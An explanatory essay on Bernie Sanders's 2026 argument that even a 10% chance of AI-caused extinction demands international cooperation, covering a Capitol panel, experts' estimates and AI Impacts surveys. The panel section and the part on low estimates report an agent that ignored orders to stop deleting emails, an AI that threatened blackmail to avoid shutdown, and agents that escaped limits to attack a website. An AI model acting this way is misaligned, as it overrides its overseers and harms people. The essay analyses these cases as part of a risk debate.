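# Bernie Sanders's "10% chance" argument for global cooperation on AI (May 2026)

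## What Sanders argued after the April 2026 panel

In early May 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, argued in social media posts and a video that even a 10% chance of uncontrolled artificial intelligence (AI) destroying humanity demands coordination between governments. A few days earlier, he had hosted a public discussion at the US Capitol with two scientists from North American universities and two scholars from Beijing. Nearly everything in his argument had come up in that discussion. Sanders, who sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2016 and 2020, was one of the few members of Congress who spoke often about the chance that AI could end human life.

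AI researchers have been giving estimates like the 10% for years. When asked how likely it is that AI will kill all humans, or do permanent harm on a comparable scale, many answer with a percentage. People in the field often call this extinction estimate a "p(doom)". One of the best known is the 10 to 20% given by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

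Sanders told his audience at the Capitol that he had not come to the subject as "a big tech guy" and that he had a hard time running his own television. The Kashmir Reader reported that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a bill for an immediate moratorium on new AI data centers until strong federal safeguards exist.

Sanders differed more from his colleagues on China. Most of Washington, in both parties, treated AI as a race to build more capable systems first, which puts competitors under pressure to spend less time on safety. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* described his call to work with Beijing as a break with that approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized him for inviting Chinese scientists. Sanders replied, as reported in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists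 on AI* (2026), that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down with each other.

### The panel of 29 April

The discussion was on the evening of Wednesday 29 April 2026 and ran for roughly 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Sanders streamed it live, and the Chinese guests joined online. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has a full transcript but wrongly gives the date as "Friday (April 30)". The time difference may explain part of the error, since it was already seven on Thursday morning for the guests in Beijing. The Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) also gives 30 April.

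Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, organized a 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months, which more than a thousand people signed. The same year, David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, initiated a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on China's national expert committee on AI governance. Xue Lan, who has spent a career on science and technology policy at Tsinghua University, chairs that committee.

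Sanders did not invite a skeptic to the panel. Zeng mentioned there that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, and Krueger had started the extinction statement. The panelists' agreement is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

Sanders's Senate office wrote in its invitation, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, that the people building AI "admit they may not be able to control it". Sanders began his opening speech with nearer harms: tens of millions of lost jobs, young people who lean on chatbots for emotional support, mass surveillance, and elections in which voters cannot tell truth from lies. He then turned to a prospect he considered more frightening, that AI could become smarter than people and they could lose control of it. He said the richest people in the world were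 building "a runaway train with no brakes".

Sanders supported his argument by reading out quotations, including Hinton's 10 to 20% figure and warnings from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao and from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. He said one might have expected such warnings to lead to a pause in development or a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, but neither had happened. He added that the Senate had not seriously discussed the matter. He called for "international cooperation between the nations of the world", which Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* also quoted.

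In the speech, Sanders had already cited the experts, described the danger and proposed the remedy. He used Hinton's figure to show how worried a leading scientist was, but he did not say how large a risk has to be before governments must act on it.

### The answers to the "10 to 20%" question

Sanders then asked his guests whether Hinton and others who see a 10 to 20% chance that humanity will end were exaggerating.

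Tegmark said that they were "sugarcoating it". Citing his own paper from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, he put the risk that "we basically end civilization as we know it" well above 20% if development goes ahead with no regulation. Krueger also put the risk above Hinton's range, at more than 50% "if we don't do anything". He added that surveys show most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

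Zeng agreed that the danger was real but gave no number. He argued that nobody has scientific evidence that a superintelligence could be kept safe enough, or a practical method for doing it. He also thought catastrophe could come sooner and from weaker systems, because people credit present-day AI with understanding it does not have.

Sanders never asked Xue the question, and instead asked him whether the international community had come together to deal with AI as it had with nuclear war and pandemics. Xue said efforts so far were "not enough and not very effective", and he blamed great uncertainty about the risks, rules that change more slowly than the technology, and the rivalry between the major AI powers.

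The answers are not directly comparable. Hinton's figure, as Sanders quoted it, is about AI wiping people out, whereas Tegmark spoke of the end of civilization as we know it, which some people might survive. Tegmark and Krueger also both made their answers conditional on governments leaving the technology alone. That makes their estimates useful in an argument about whether to act, because they describe the risk if nobody does. But such estimates will tend to be higher than those from someone who assumes that governments will step in at some point, and the two kinds should not be averaged together.

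All of these figures are subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly a person believes something will happen. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires in similar houses, but there are no known cases of civilizations building superintelligence to count. Two careful people can therefore look at the same evidence and arrive at 5% and 50% without either having miscounted.

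Such a number is also hard to interpret without the period it covers. A 10% chance over a century is a much smaller yearly risk than a 10% chance over a decade. Sanders gave no period when he read out Hinton's range. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, did give one in September 2026, when he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

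### How people might lose control

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. On the panel, Tegmark stressed that AI companies openly say they want to build it, and that they do not mean a slightly better chatbot. Krueger said that the leading companies already use AI to write almost all of their code and are trying to automate the research behind their next systems. He guessed that superintelligence might take about five years and said he would be surprised if it took twenty.

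Krueger explained how people could lose control of an AI system, meaning that they could no longer correct it or shut it down when it acts against their wishes. Companies are building agents, which are systems that work toward a goal over long periods without supervision. Developers hope to keep agents safe mainly by giving them the right goals, which is called alignment, but they have no reliable way to do this. An agent whose goal is slightly wrong has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Researchers also cannot yet look inside a system and tell whether its goal is wrong. At a recent workshop of people who work on this problem, Krueger had asked who thought it was solved, and no one raised a hand.

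The panel offered two cases as early signs. Krueger described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI agent to tidy an inbox. The agent began deleting all of the emails and continued while the researcher repeatedly messaged it to stop. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI system was told it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found evidence in the email system that the executive responsible for the shutdown was having an affair, and threatened to tell the executive's wife and colleagues. Tegmark took this as confirmation of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's prediction, made almost twenty years earlier, that a smart enough system with any goal will try to avoid an early shutdown.

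These cases make the first steps of Krueger's account easier to believe, but they are much weaker evidence for the later ones. The blackmail happened in an experiment, and Krueger called the inbox "a very low-stakes setting". A 10% estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on judgments about how much more capable the systems will become, how many people will depend on them, and whether anyone will have solved alignment by then.

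Zeng gave a somewhat different account, in which loss of control depends on whether people hand decisions over to AI and whether they can still tell when and how they should intervene. He thought the speed at which AI systems process information already makes that harder to tell. He also argued, from Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of formal proof, that a provably 100% safe AI may be impossible. That goes somewhat further than the theorems do. Turing's result rules out a single procedure that settles such questions for every possible program, but someone might still be able to prove a particular program safe. Zeng's practical advice, to get as much safety as possible before moving up to more powerful systems, does not depend on this argument.

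Zeng was also more hopeful than Krueger about where AI might lead. Krueger thought that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely cause people to lose control over the future and eventually lose the basic resources they need to live. Zeng could imagine a "super altruistic" AI that lives alongside humans and other species, provided that people first start treating weaker creatures better.

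Later, on 11 May, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* defined superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control. This definition excludes an AI smarter than any human that people could still switch off, so it already assumes the danger. Keeping superhuman intelligence separate from loss of control is clearer, because one of the main disagreements about extinction estimates is how likely the first is to lead to the second.

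### From Krueger's remark to the May posts

Late in the discussion, Sanders raised the industry's claim that regulation would cost the United States the AI race. Krueger said that when he argued for slowing down, the most common responses were "what about China?" and the belief that nothing can be done. He said no one could convince him that American officials had gone to China and other countries, told them that AI could kill everyone, and proposed stopping it together. He added that "even if you think this is a 10% chance of extinction" in the next ten years, going ahead is still "insane" and unlike anything people have faced before.

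When answering a question about rivalry with China, a person who had just given a figure above 50% argued from a much lower one instead. The May posts make broadly the same argument.

In his first follow-up, on Thursday 30 April, Sanders wrote that he did not understand "how anyone can ignore when the world's leading AI scientists tell us" that AI smarter than humans could operate independently of human control, with possibly catastrophic results. He gave no number, at least in the passages that others quoted. Axios added the line to its story that week. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk called Doom Debates, read out a longer version on a livestream the next day. In it, Sanders says that he does understand why the billionaires who own the industry want more wealth and power, and why they are not concerned about job losses or the erosion of privacy. He writes "I get it" after each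 of these.

The post appeals to the scientists' authority and to self-preservation. It gives readers who trust the scientists a reason to worry, but it is less persuasive to readers who think the scientists are probably wrong, because it does not explain why governments should act on an unlikely danger.

In posts and a video in early May 2026, Sanders argued that even a 10% chance of uncontrolled AI destroying humanity is enough to demand international coordination. This is a paraphrase of his argument, and it leaves unclear what period, if any, the 10% covers and whether "destroying humanity" means that everyone dies or includes a collapse that some people survive.

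Sanders may have taken the idea from Krueger, who had used the same number in the same way in front of him only days before, but the resemblance does not prove it. Ten percent is also the bottom of the Hinton range that Sanders had read out at the start of the evening, and it is the round number in Krueger's remark about surveys. Debaters have long argued from the lowest figure an opponent might concede, and a politician with Sanders's experience would not have needed to learn this from Krueger. Their conclusions also differed. Krueger wanted the development of the technology stopped, while Sanders, as paraphrased in May, asked governments to coordinate and left open what they should agree on.

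Sanders was still making a similar case in December, when he called for a state of emergency over AI. In TMZ's *Bernie Sanders Warns A.I. Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), he argued that the possibility of disaster is too serious to ignore even if the experts who warned him turn out to be wrong. On one reading, this follows directly from the 10% argument. If the true chance of disaster is 10%, then nine times out of ten the disaster does not happen, and people will say the experts were wrong even though their estimate was sound. A safe outcome would not show that the precautions were a mistake. On another reading, Sanders means that governments should act even if the 10% estimate was far too high. The 10% argument does not support that bolder claim.

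### The argument in four premises

Sanders did not lay his case out in numbered steps. Put together from the May argument, his remarks on the panel and the post of 30 April, it comes to this:

1. Experts put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% or more.
2. Their estimates deserve weight.
3. A 10% chance of that outcome is too high to accept without action.
4. No country can remove the risk alone.

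Therefore, governments must coordinate.

If there is a level of risk above which governments have a duty to act, the third premise, that even 10% is enough, puts that level at 10% or below. If that is right, the conclusion does not depend on whether Hinton's 20%, Tegmark's "a lot higher" or Krueger's 50% is the best estimate, since all of them exceed 10%. Sanders therefore does not have to settle the experts' disagreement or defend the most alarming estimates, which an audience is most likely to doubt.

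The "even 10%" argument applies only to people who put the chance at 10% or higher. It gives someone who thinks the chance is 1% no reason to act, because it doesn't establish whether 1% would also be too high. It is easy to end up below 10% without dismissing the experts. Someone who gives equal weight to a scientist who says 10% and one who says 0.1% arrives at about 5%. The argument works for that person only if 5% is also too high, and Sanders would have to say so and explain why.

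The second premise is therefore more demanding than the first, which is only a report of what certain people say and could be true even if all of them were badly mistaken. The second is that their statements give a senator, or a voter, a reason to hold a similar belief. That requires the experts' numbers to be informative enough that a reasonable listener would not discount them to almost nothing, though they need not be right to within a few points. Sanders supported the premise mostly with credentials. On the panel he introduced Hinton as a Nobel laureate, Yao as a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Bengio as the most cited living scientist. Such credentials are good evidence that someone understands how AI systems work, but it is less obvious that they make someone good at forecasting what societies will do with those systems over the coming decades.

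The third premise is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and no survey of computer scientists can settle it. Two people could agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about what to do, for instance because one of them expects AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions, or thinks the available precautions would also do serious damage.

Sanders drew on the Cold War for the fourth. He said on the panel that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev understood that a nuclear war would be bad for both of their countries, whatever else divided them, and he thought the same was true of losing control of AI. Xue made a similar point about safety in general: "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." If an AI system that escapes control in one country can do harm everywhere, a government that restrains only its own companies is still exposed to the risks created by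 companies elsewhere.

That supports the premise as written, but the conclusion needs a little more. The fact that no country can remove the risk alone doesn't show that countries can remove it together, or even reduce it much. Governments that distrust each other would have to be able to coordinate, and their coordination would have to change what the companies build. Krueger answered on the panel that nobody has tried.

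## Where individual scientists' estimates come from

Geoffrey Hinton gave his "10 to 20%" estimate as early as June 2024, in a Q&A with METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. He said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. He didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and 10 to 20% seemed plausible to him after accounting for the opinions of everybody he knew. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, includes only the "more than 50 percent" figure.

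The thirty-year horizon dates from December 2024, when Hinton was asked on BBC Radio 4's Today programme whether his views on an AI apocalypse had changed. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he answered. NDTV reported this as the chance of human extinction over the next three decades and as an increase from his earlier 10%. However, the answer it quotes gives no time frame, and the increase was not new because Hinton had already given the same range in June.

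### How Hinton arrives at the number

In the 2024 account, Hinton starts from his own view and lowers it because people he respects disagree. He gave no formula, but if his own view were 50% and his colleagues averaged 5%, a weighted average of 15% would give his view a weight of about 22% and theirs 78%. That is a lot of deference for someone who helped to invent the technology, but it is a reasonable way to treat colleagues who reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

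Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% already takes the skeptics' views into account, so it is not an independent opinion. Averaging 15% from that range with a skeptic's 1% counts the skeptics twice. A listener who wants to combine the two views would do better to start from Hinton's own figure of more than 50%.

Hinton explained the number somewhat differently in June 2025 on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, which The Singju Post transcribed. He placed himself between two positions he called extreme. Yann LeCun, his former postdoctoral researcher, thinks people will always stay in control because they will build AI to be obedient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton said his own 10 to 20% was "just gut". He based it on the idea that people still make these systems and are "pretty ingenious", so with enough research they might find a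 way to build AI that never wants to harm them.

On the first account, the number is well below 50% because colleagues disagree. On the second, it is low because people may solve the problem, so the estimate depends on how hard they try. In November 2026 Hinton told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He gave no number, but he said people could still do a lot to prevent it and were not putting in nearly enough effort. If he believes that, an estimate based on human ingenuity should probably have gone up.

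On the podcast, Hinton also separated the harm people might do with AI from the risk that AI gets very smart and decides it doesn't need people. He said he talks mainly about the second. His 10 to 20% estimate therefore probably leaves out cases such as a small cult using AI to design a virus, which many other estimates include.

### What Sanders's quotation left out

Sanders quoted Hinton as saying there is a "10 to 20% chance for AI to wipe us out". The closest match in Hinton's own words comes from the podcast, where he said he often gives a "10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out". Sanders had the number and the outcome right, but he left out the next sentence, in which Hinton called it gut feeling. He also left out the time horizon and Hinton's personal estimate, which was higher.

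These omissions do not all favor Sanders. Including "just gut" would have made the figure sound less scientific to his audience, but including the 50% would have made it more alarming. According to Pekingnology's transcript, David Krueger said on the panel a few minutes later that Hinton personally believes the risk is "more like 50%, a coin flip" and lowers it only because of other experts' views. That is a fair summary of Hinton's 2024 remark, though slightly milder, since Hinton said "more than" 50%.

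The missing time horizon matters more, because Hinton has kept changing it. In July 2025 he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within twenty years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* On 9 September 2026 a BBC Newsnight presenter asked him about a claim that covered only the next ten years. He replied that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported.

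The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed more of the interview in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Hinton said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that 1% would be silly. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less. That same week, Common Dreams still gave his estimate as 10 to 20% "within three decades".

According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the figure was "not grounded on science", and Hinton replied in October that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk. That makes "10 to 20%" closer to a warning than to a measurement. It still reflects a belief about the size of the risk, since he rejects 1% and has said that his own view is far higher than the figure he usually gives.

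### Outcome, horizon and condition

An extinction estimate is clear only if it specifies what happens, by when, and under what circumstances. Most public estimates leave out at least one of these.

Estimates from Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, differ greatly depending on the outcome. In 2023 he put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%. A reporter could accurately call either figure his "p(doom)". The larger one includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost the power to decide what happens to them, often called disempowerment. The smaller one also includes futures in which some people survive, so it is not strictly an estimate of extinction.

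Hinton has given the same range for two different outcomes. In a television interview in April 2025, he said there was a "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", and called this a "wild guess", according to Fortune. Two months later, he gave the same range for AI wiping people out. The two estimates are consistent only if he thinks an AI takeover would nearly always kill everyone, but he was probably not being that precise.

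The yearly risk implied by a 10% chance depends on the time horizon. If the danger is spread evenly, a 10% chance over thirty years is about 0.35% a year. Over ten years it is about 1.05% a year, a rate that would give a 27% chance over thirty years. The danger would probably not be spread evenly, because most of it is supposed to come after someone builds superintelligence. For that reason, Christiano counted his ten years from that event. His 20% does not include an estimate of when it will happen.

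The condition is the easiest of the three to overlook. One scientist might think there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence in the next decade, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if they do, which makes 10% overall. Another might be certain that someone will build it and think there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone, which also makes 10%. Sanders's argument treats these answers as the same, although the first scientist has a strong reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence and the second may care more about making it safer.

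An estimate can also be conditional on what governments and companies do, as in Tegmark's and Krueger's answers on the panel. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that a single number hides the difference between people who think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe and people who think it can but won't. This is a good objection, and it matters for Sanders's case because a high estimate is a much stronger reason to coordinate when it comes from someone who thinks prevention is possible than when it comes from someone who thinks nothing will work.

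### Hubinger, Coxon and the September 2026 statements

The clearest statement of a 10% risk came more than four months after the panel. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed in a post, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at over 10% within the next decade.

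Hubinger's estimate is unusual in having a definite outcome and time horizon. He did not state a condition, but the rest of what he wrote suggests what he was assuming. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* quoted him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). He worried that AI might soon start to improve itself. So nearly all of his 10% concerns systems that did not exist when he wrote.

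Some news reports confused the two men. Briefly News called Hubinger a former employee, though it was Coxon who had left, and 凤凰网 attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon. Their time frames also differ, since Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030 and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036.

Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave no examples, documents or proposals that the public or regulators could act on. This seriously weakens Coxon's charge that the companies behave irresponsibly. It matters less to what AI researchers believe, because Hubinger confirmed his own belief under his name. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Marketing is hard to rule out, but a company gains little when its head of alignment research announces that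 it has no plan for controlling its future products. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, so he had less to gain than most people in the industry.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the latest figure for each person, and two for Hinton because his horizon changed.

| Person and date | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | Not stated | NDTV |
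| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | Extinction | 10 years, in the claim put to him | Not stated | Semafor |
| Max Tegmark, April 2026 | "A lot higher than 20%" | End of civilization as we know it | Not stated | No regulation | Pekingnology |
| David Krueger, April 2026 | Above 50% | Extinction or something as bad | Not stated | Nobody acts | Pekingnology |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | "Catastrophic" | Not stated | Not stated | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
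| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | All humans killed | 10 years | Not stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, reported September 2026 | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated | Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* |

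Only Hinton and Hubinger estimated the chance of literal extinction over a definite period. The others who gave high figures were worried about a wider range of outcomes or gave no time frame, so their estimates support "10% or more" only if "destroys humanity" includes disasters that some people survive.

Bengio's figure is three years old, and the warning from him that Sanders quoted on the panel didn't include a number. Old figures can be very misleading because estimates can change quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his estimate had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years.

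The first half of Sanders's first premise is true if it means that several leading scientists put the risk at 10% or more, but false if it means that leading scientists agree on this. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, yet LeCun puts the risk far lower than the other two. Estimates from well-known people vary so widely, up to the 99.99% of AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that a speaker can support almost any figure by choosing whom to quote. Surveys of many researchers are a better guide to how common each view is.

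### The reasoning behind a high estimate

People with high estimates usually start from the superintelligence that companies say they are building. Tegmark told the panel that anyone who wants to know what happens to a less intelligent species should go to the Washington zoo and look at who is in the cages. The comparison makes it plausible that the more capable side ends up in control. It doesn't show that AI would want anything, so the rest of the argument is meant to establish that.

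The next step is Krueger's point that developers cannot reliably set or check an AI system's goals. Tegmark explained that checking is hard because developers do not program intelligence into today's systems, as they did with the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They feed a simple design enormous amounts of data and computing power until it can do things they don't fundamentally understand. Tegmark's group at MIT spent years trying to work out what happens inside such systems. He told the panel he had decided to leave that field because people were much closer to building something they could lose control of than to understanding it.

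A system whose goals are slightly wrong can become dangerous without hating anyone. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's argument that an AI given a task will work out subgoals, the intermediate steps that help with the task, and that these may lead it to want to get rid of people. The resistance to shutdown that Krueger described comes from one such subgoal, staying switched on. Another is gaining more control over its surroundings, and people who try to correct the system get in the way of both.

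The last step is from loss of control to mass death. Hinton told Channel 4 News that a superintelligent AI that saw people as an obstacle "could easily get rid of us", and on Newsnight he mentioned cyberattacks and lethal viruses. This step has the least evidence behind it. Christiano's 2023 figures suggest that he had doubts about it too. If nearly all the futures in which most people die fall within his 46% chance of irreversible disaster, he thought that fewer than half of those disasters would kill most people.

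Small disagreements about each step can produce large disagreements about the total. For example, an estimate might involve four steps: someone builds superintelligence, its goals are dangerously wrong, people fail to stop it, and everyone dies. A person who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at 41%. At 50% for each step, the total is about 6%, which is below Sanders's 10%, and at 20% it is 0.16%. People who understand the technology equally well can therefore reach very different estimates. Hinton says he does not work this way.

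### The reasoning behind a low estimate

According to Hinton, LeCun disputes the second step. He argues that because people design these systems, they can design them to obey, and that an obedient system stays under control however capable it becomes. Someone who accepts this has little need to worry about the later steps, because a system that does what people want would not resist them.

Another reason for a low estimate is that current AI is still limited. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. If those abilities arrive gradually, developers may see failures while the stakes are still low and correct them. This is a good reason to think the danger is not immediate, but it is less reassuring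 about the next ten years, especially if AI starts to speed up its own development, as Hubinger fears.

An incident in 2026 made LeCun's appeal to obedience harder to accept. AI agents at OpenAI escaped the limits set for them and attacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, and the incident was far from a takeover, but OpenAI had strong reasons to want obedient agents and did not get them. Engineers may well learn to build better ones, as LeCun could answer, but his argument would then depend on future research, much as Hinton's hopes do.

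Huang was more emphatic, telling Axios (2026) in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that overreaction could slow adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. His company sells the chips AI runs on, so he has a financial interest in the matter. His complaint that Hinton's figure is not scientific is fair, and Hinton largely concedes it, but it applies equally to a figure near zero because nobody has observed what a superintelligence would do. LeCun himself says that any guess is a wild one.

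Huang also told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that AI labs should not ship systems they can't control. If companies followed that rule, the risk would be lower, and Huang's confidence would make more sense. Krueger's figure of more than 50% assumes that nobody acts, so the two men may differ partly because they expect companies and governments to act differently.

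## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters found

David Krueger told the April panel that most AI experts surveyed put the chance at 10% or more. By experts he meant "the people publishing in the top venues", according to Pekingnology's transcript. If he was right, Sanders's first premise does not depend on which scientists Sanders quoted.

Krueger did not name the surveys. His description best fits a series by AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, which surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked about the danger in several ways, and a bare majority answered 10% or more to one version of the question, which is consistent with Krueger's "most." But in the published results, the median answer for an outcome as bad as extinction has usually been 5%, meaning that at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less.

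### The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or at ICML, another major machine learning conference. It got 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The term meant unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

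The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, and a quarter gave it zero. Only about 27% were in between, so few researchers held a view close to the median.

Because "extremely bad" is vague, AI Impacts also asked some respondents more directly for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. It asked another group the same question, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause.

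AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six venues instead of two. It emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 responses (15%). It also introduced a third group, which got the direct question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The table combines the 2022 results with the 2023 results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

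| Year | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | Not reported |
| 2022 | The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | Not reported |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
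| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |

Some of the shares in the last column are inferences. Grace and colleagues write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10% on the three direct questions, depending on the wording. More than half of respondents can give at least 10% only if the median is 10% or more, so the 51.4% must belong to the question about control. The other two shares must be between 41.2% and 50%.

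The 48% from 2022 is still quoted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens its page of expert quotations with it and doesn't mention that the share fell to 38% a year later. But the share fell only on the question with five outcomes. The means and medians on the direct questions hardly changed between the two years, so the drop doesn't show that researchers had stopped worrying about extinction.

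AI Impacts also found a median of 5% in 2016, although a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, with somewhat different wording, found 2%.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

On the direct question about AI advances, the 2023 mean was more than three times the median. A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose ten researchers give these answers, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40, 80

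The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 15.8% because the last two answers account for 120 of the 158 total points. Four of the ten people gave at least 10%. All three figures are close to the real survey results. Without the person who said 80%, the mean would drop to 8.7% and the median would still be 5%.

The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher believes. The mean is the natural choice for someone who wants a single probability and cannot tell which researcher is right, because a person who picked one of the ten at random and accepted that answer would, on average, put the chance of disaster at 15.8%. However, a few very high answers, some of which may be careless, can raise the mean a lot.

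Whether Sanders's premise that experts put the chance at 10% or more is true therefore depends on which average is used. The mean is at least 10% on every direct question, but the median reaches 10% only on the question about control.

News reports in early 2024 tended to use the median and wrote that researchers saw a 5% chance of extinction, which made the field sound more united than it was. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against reading a 5% median to mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome, which would be much less alarming.

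### Krueger's "most"

Krueger spoke of extinction or something equally bad "coming from AI". The closest survey question asked directly about AI advances, and fewer than half of the respondents gave 10% or more. On the question about control, 51.4% of 661 respondents did. That result has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the survey cannot establish that a majority of researchers would have answered 10% or more.

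The three direct questions went to randomly chosen groups, so it is reasonable to combine the results. Across all three, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance must be between about 44% and 48%. Krueger's "most" is therefore a slight overstatement, and "nearly half" would have been accurate. But "most" is much closer to the truth than the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes this risk seriously.

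The answers to the question about control are the hardest of the results to take at face value, though Sanders might prefer that question because his argument was about "uncontrolled" AI. A disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds together, yet the question about control got higher answers. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the difference could have been chance, since different people answered each question, or that respondents may have found a more specific story easier to believe. The same gap appeared in 2023 with about four times as many people answering the question about control, which makes chance a poor explanation and suggests that mentioning control raised people's estimates.

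Another problem is that the direct questions count disempowerment along with extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to common criticisms in *FAQ*. She concedes there that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but she sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in other disasters. The figures fit Krueger's phrase well but are weaker support for Hinton's "wipe us out".

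Most of the answers also have no time limit. When AI Impacts set one, it was 100 years, whereas Evan Hubinger had 10 years in mind.

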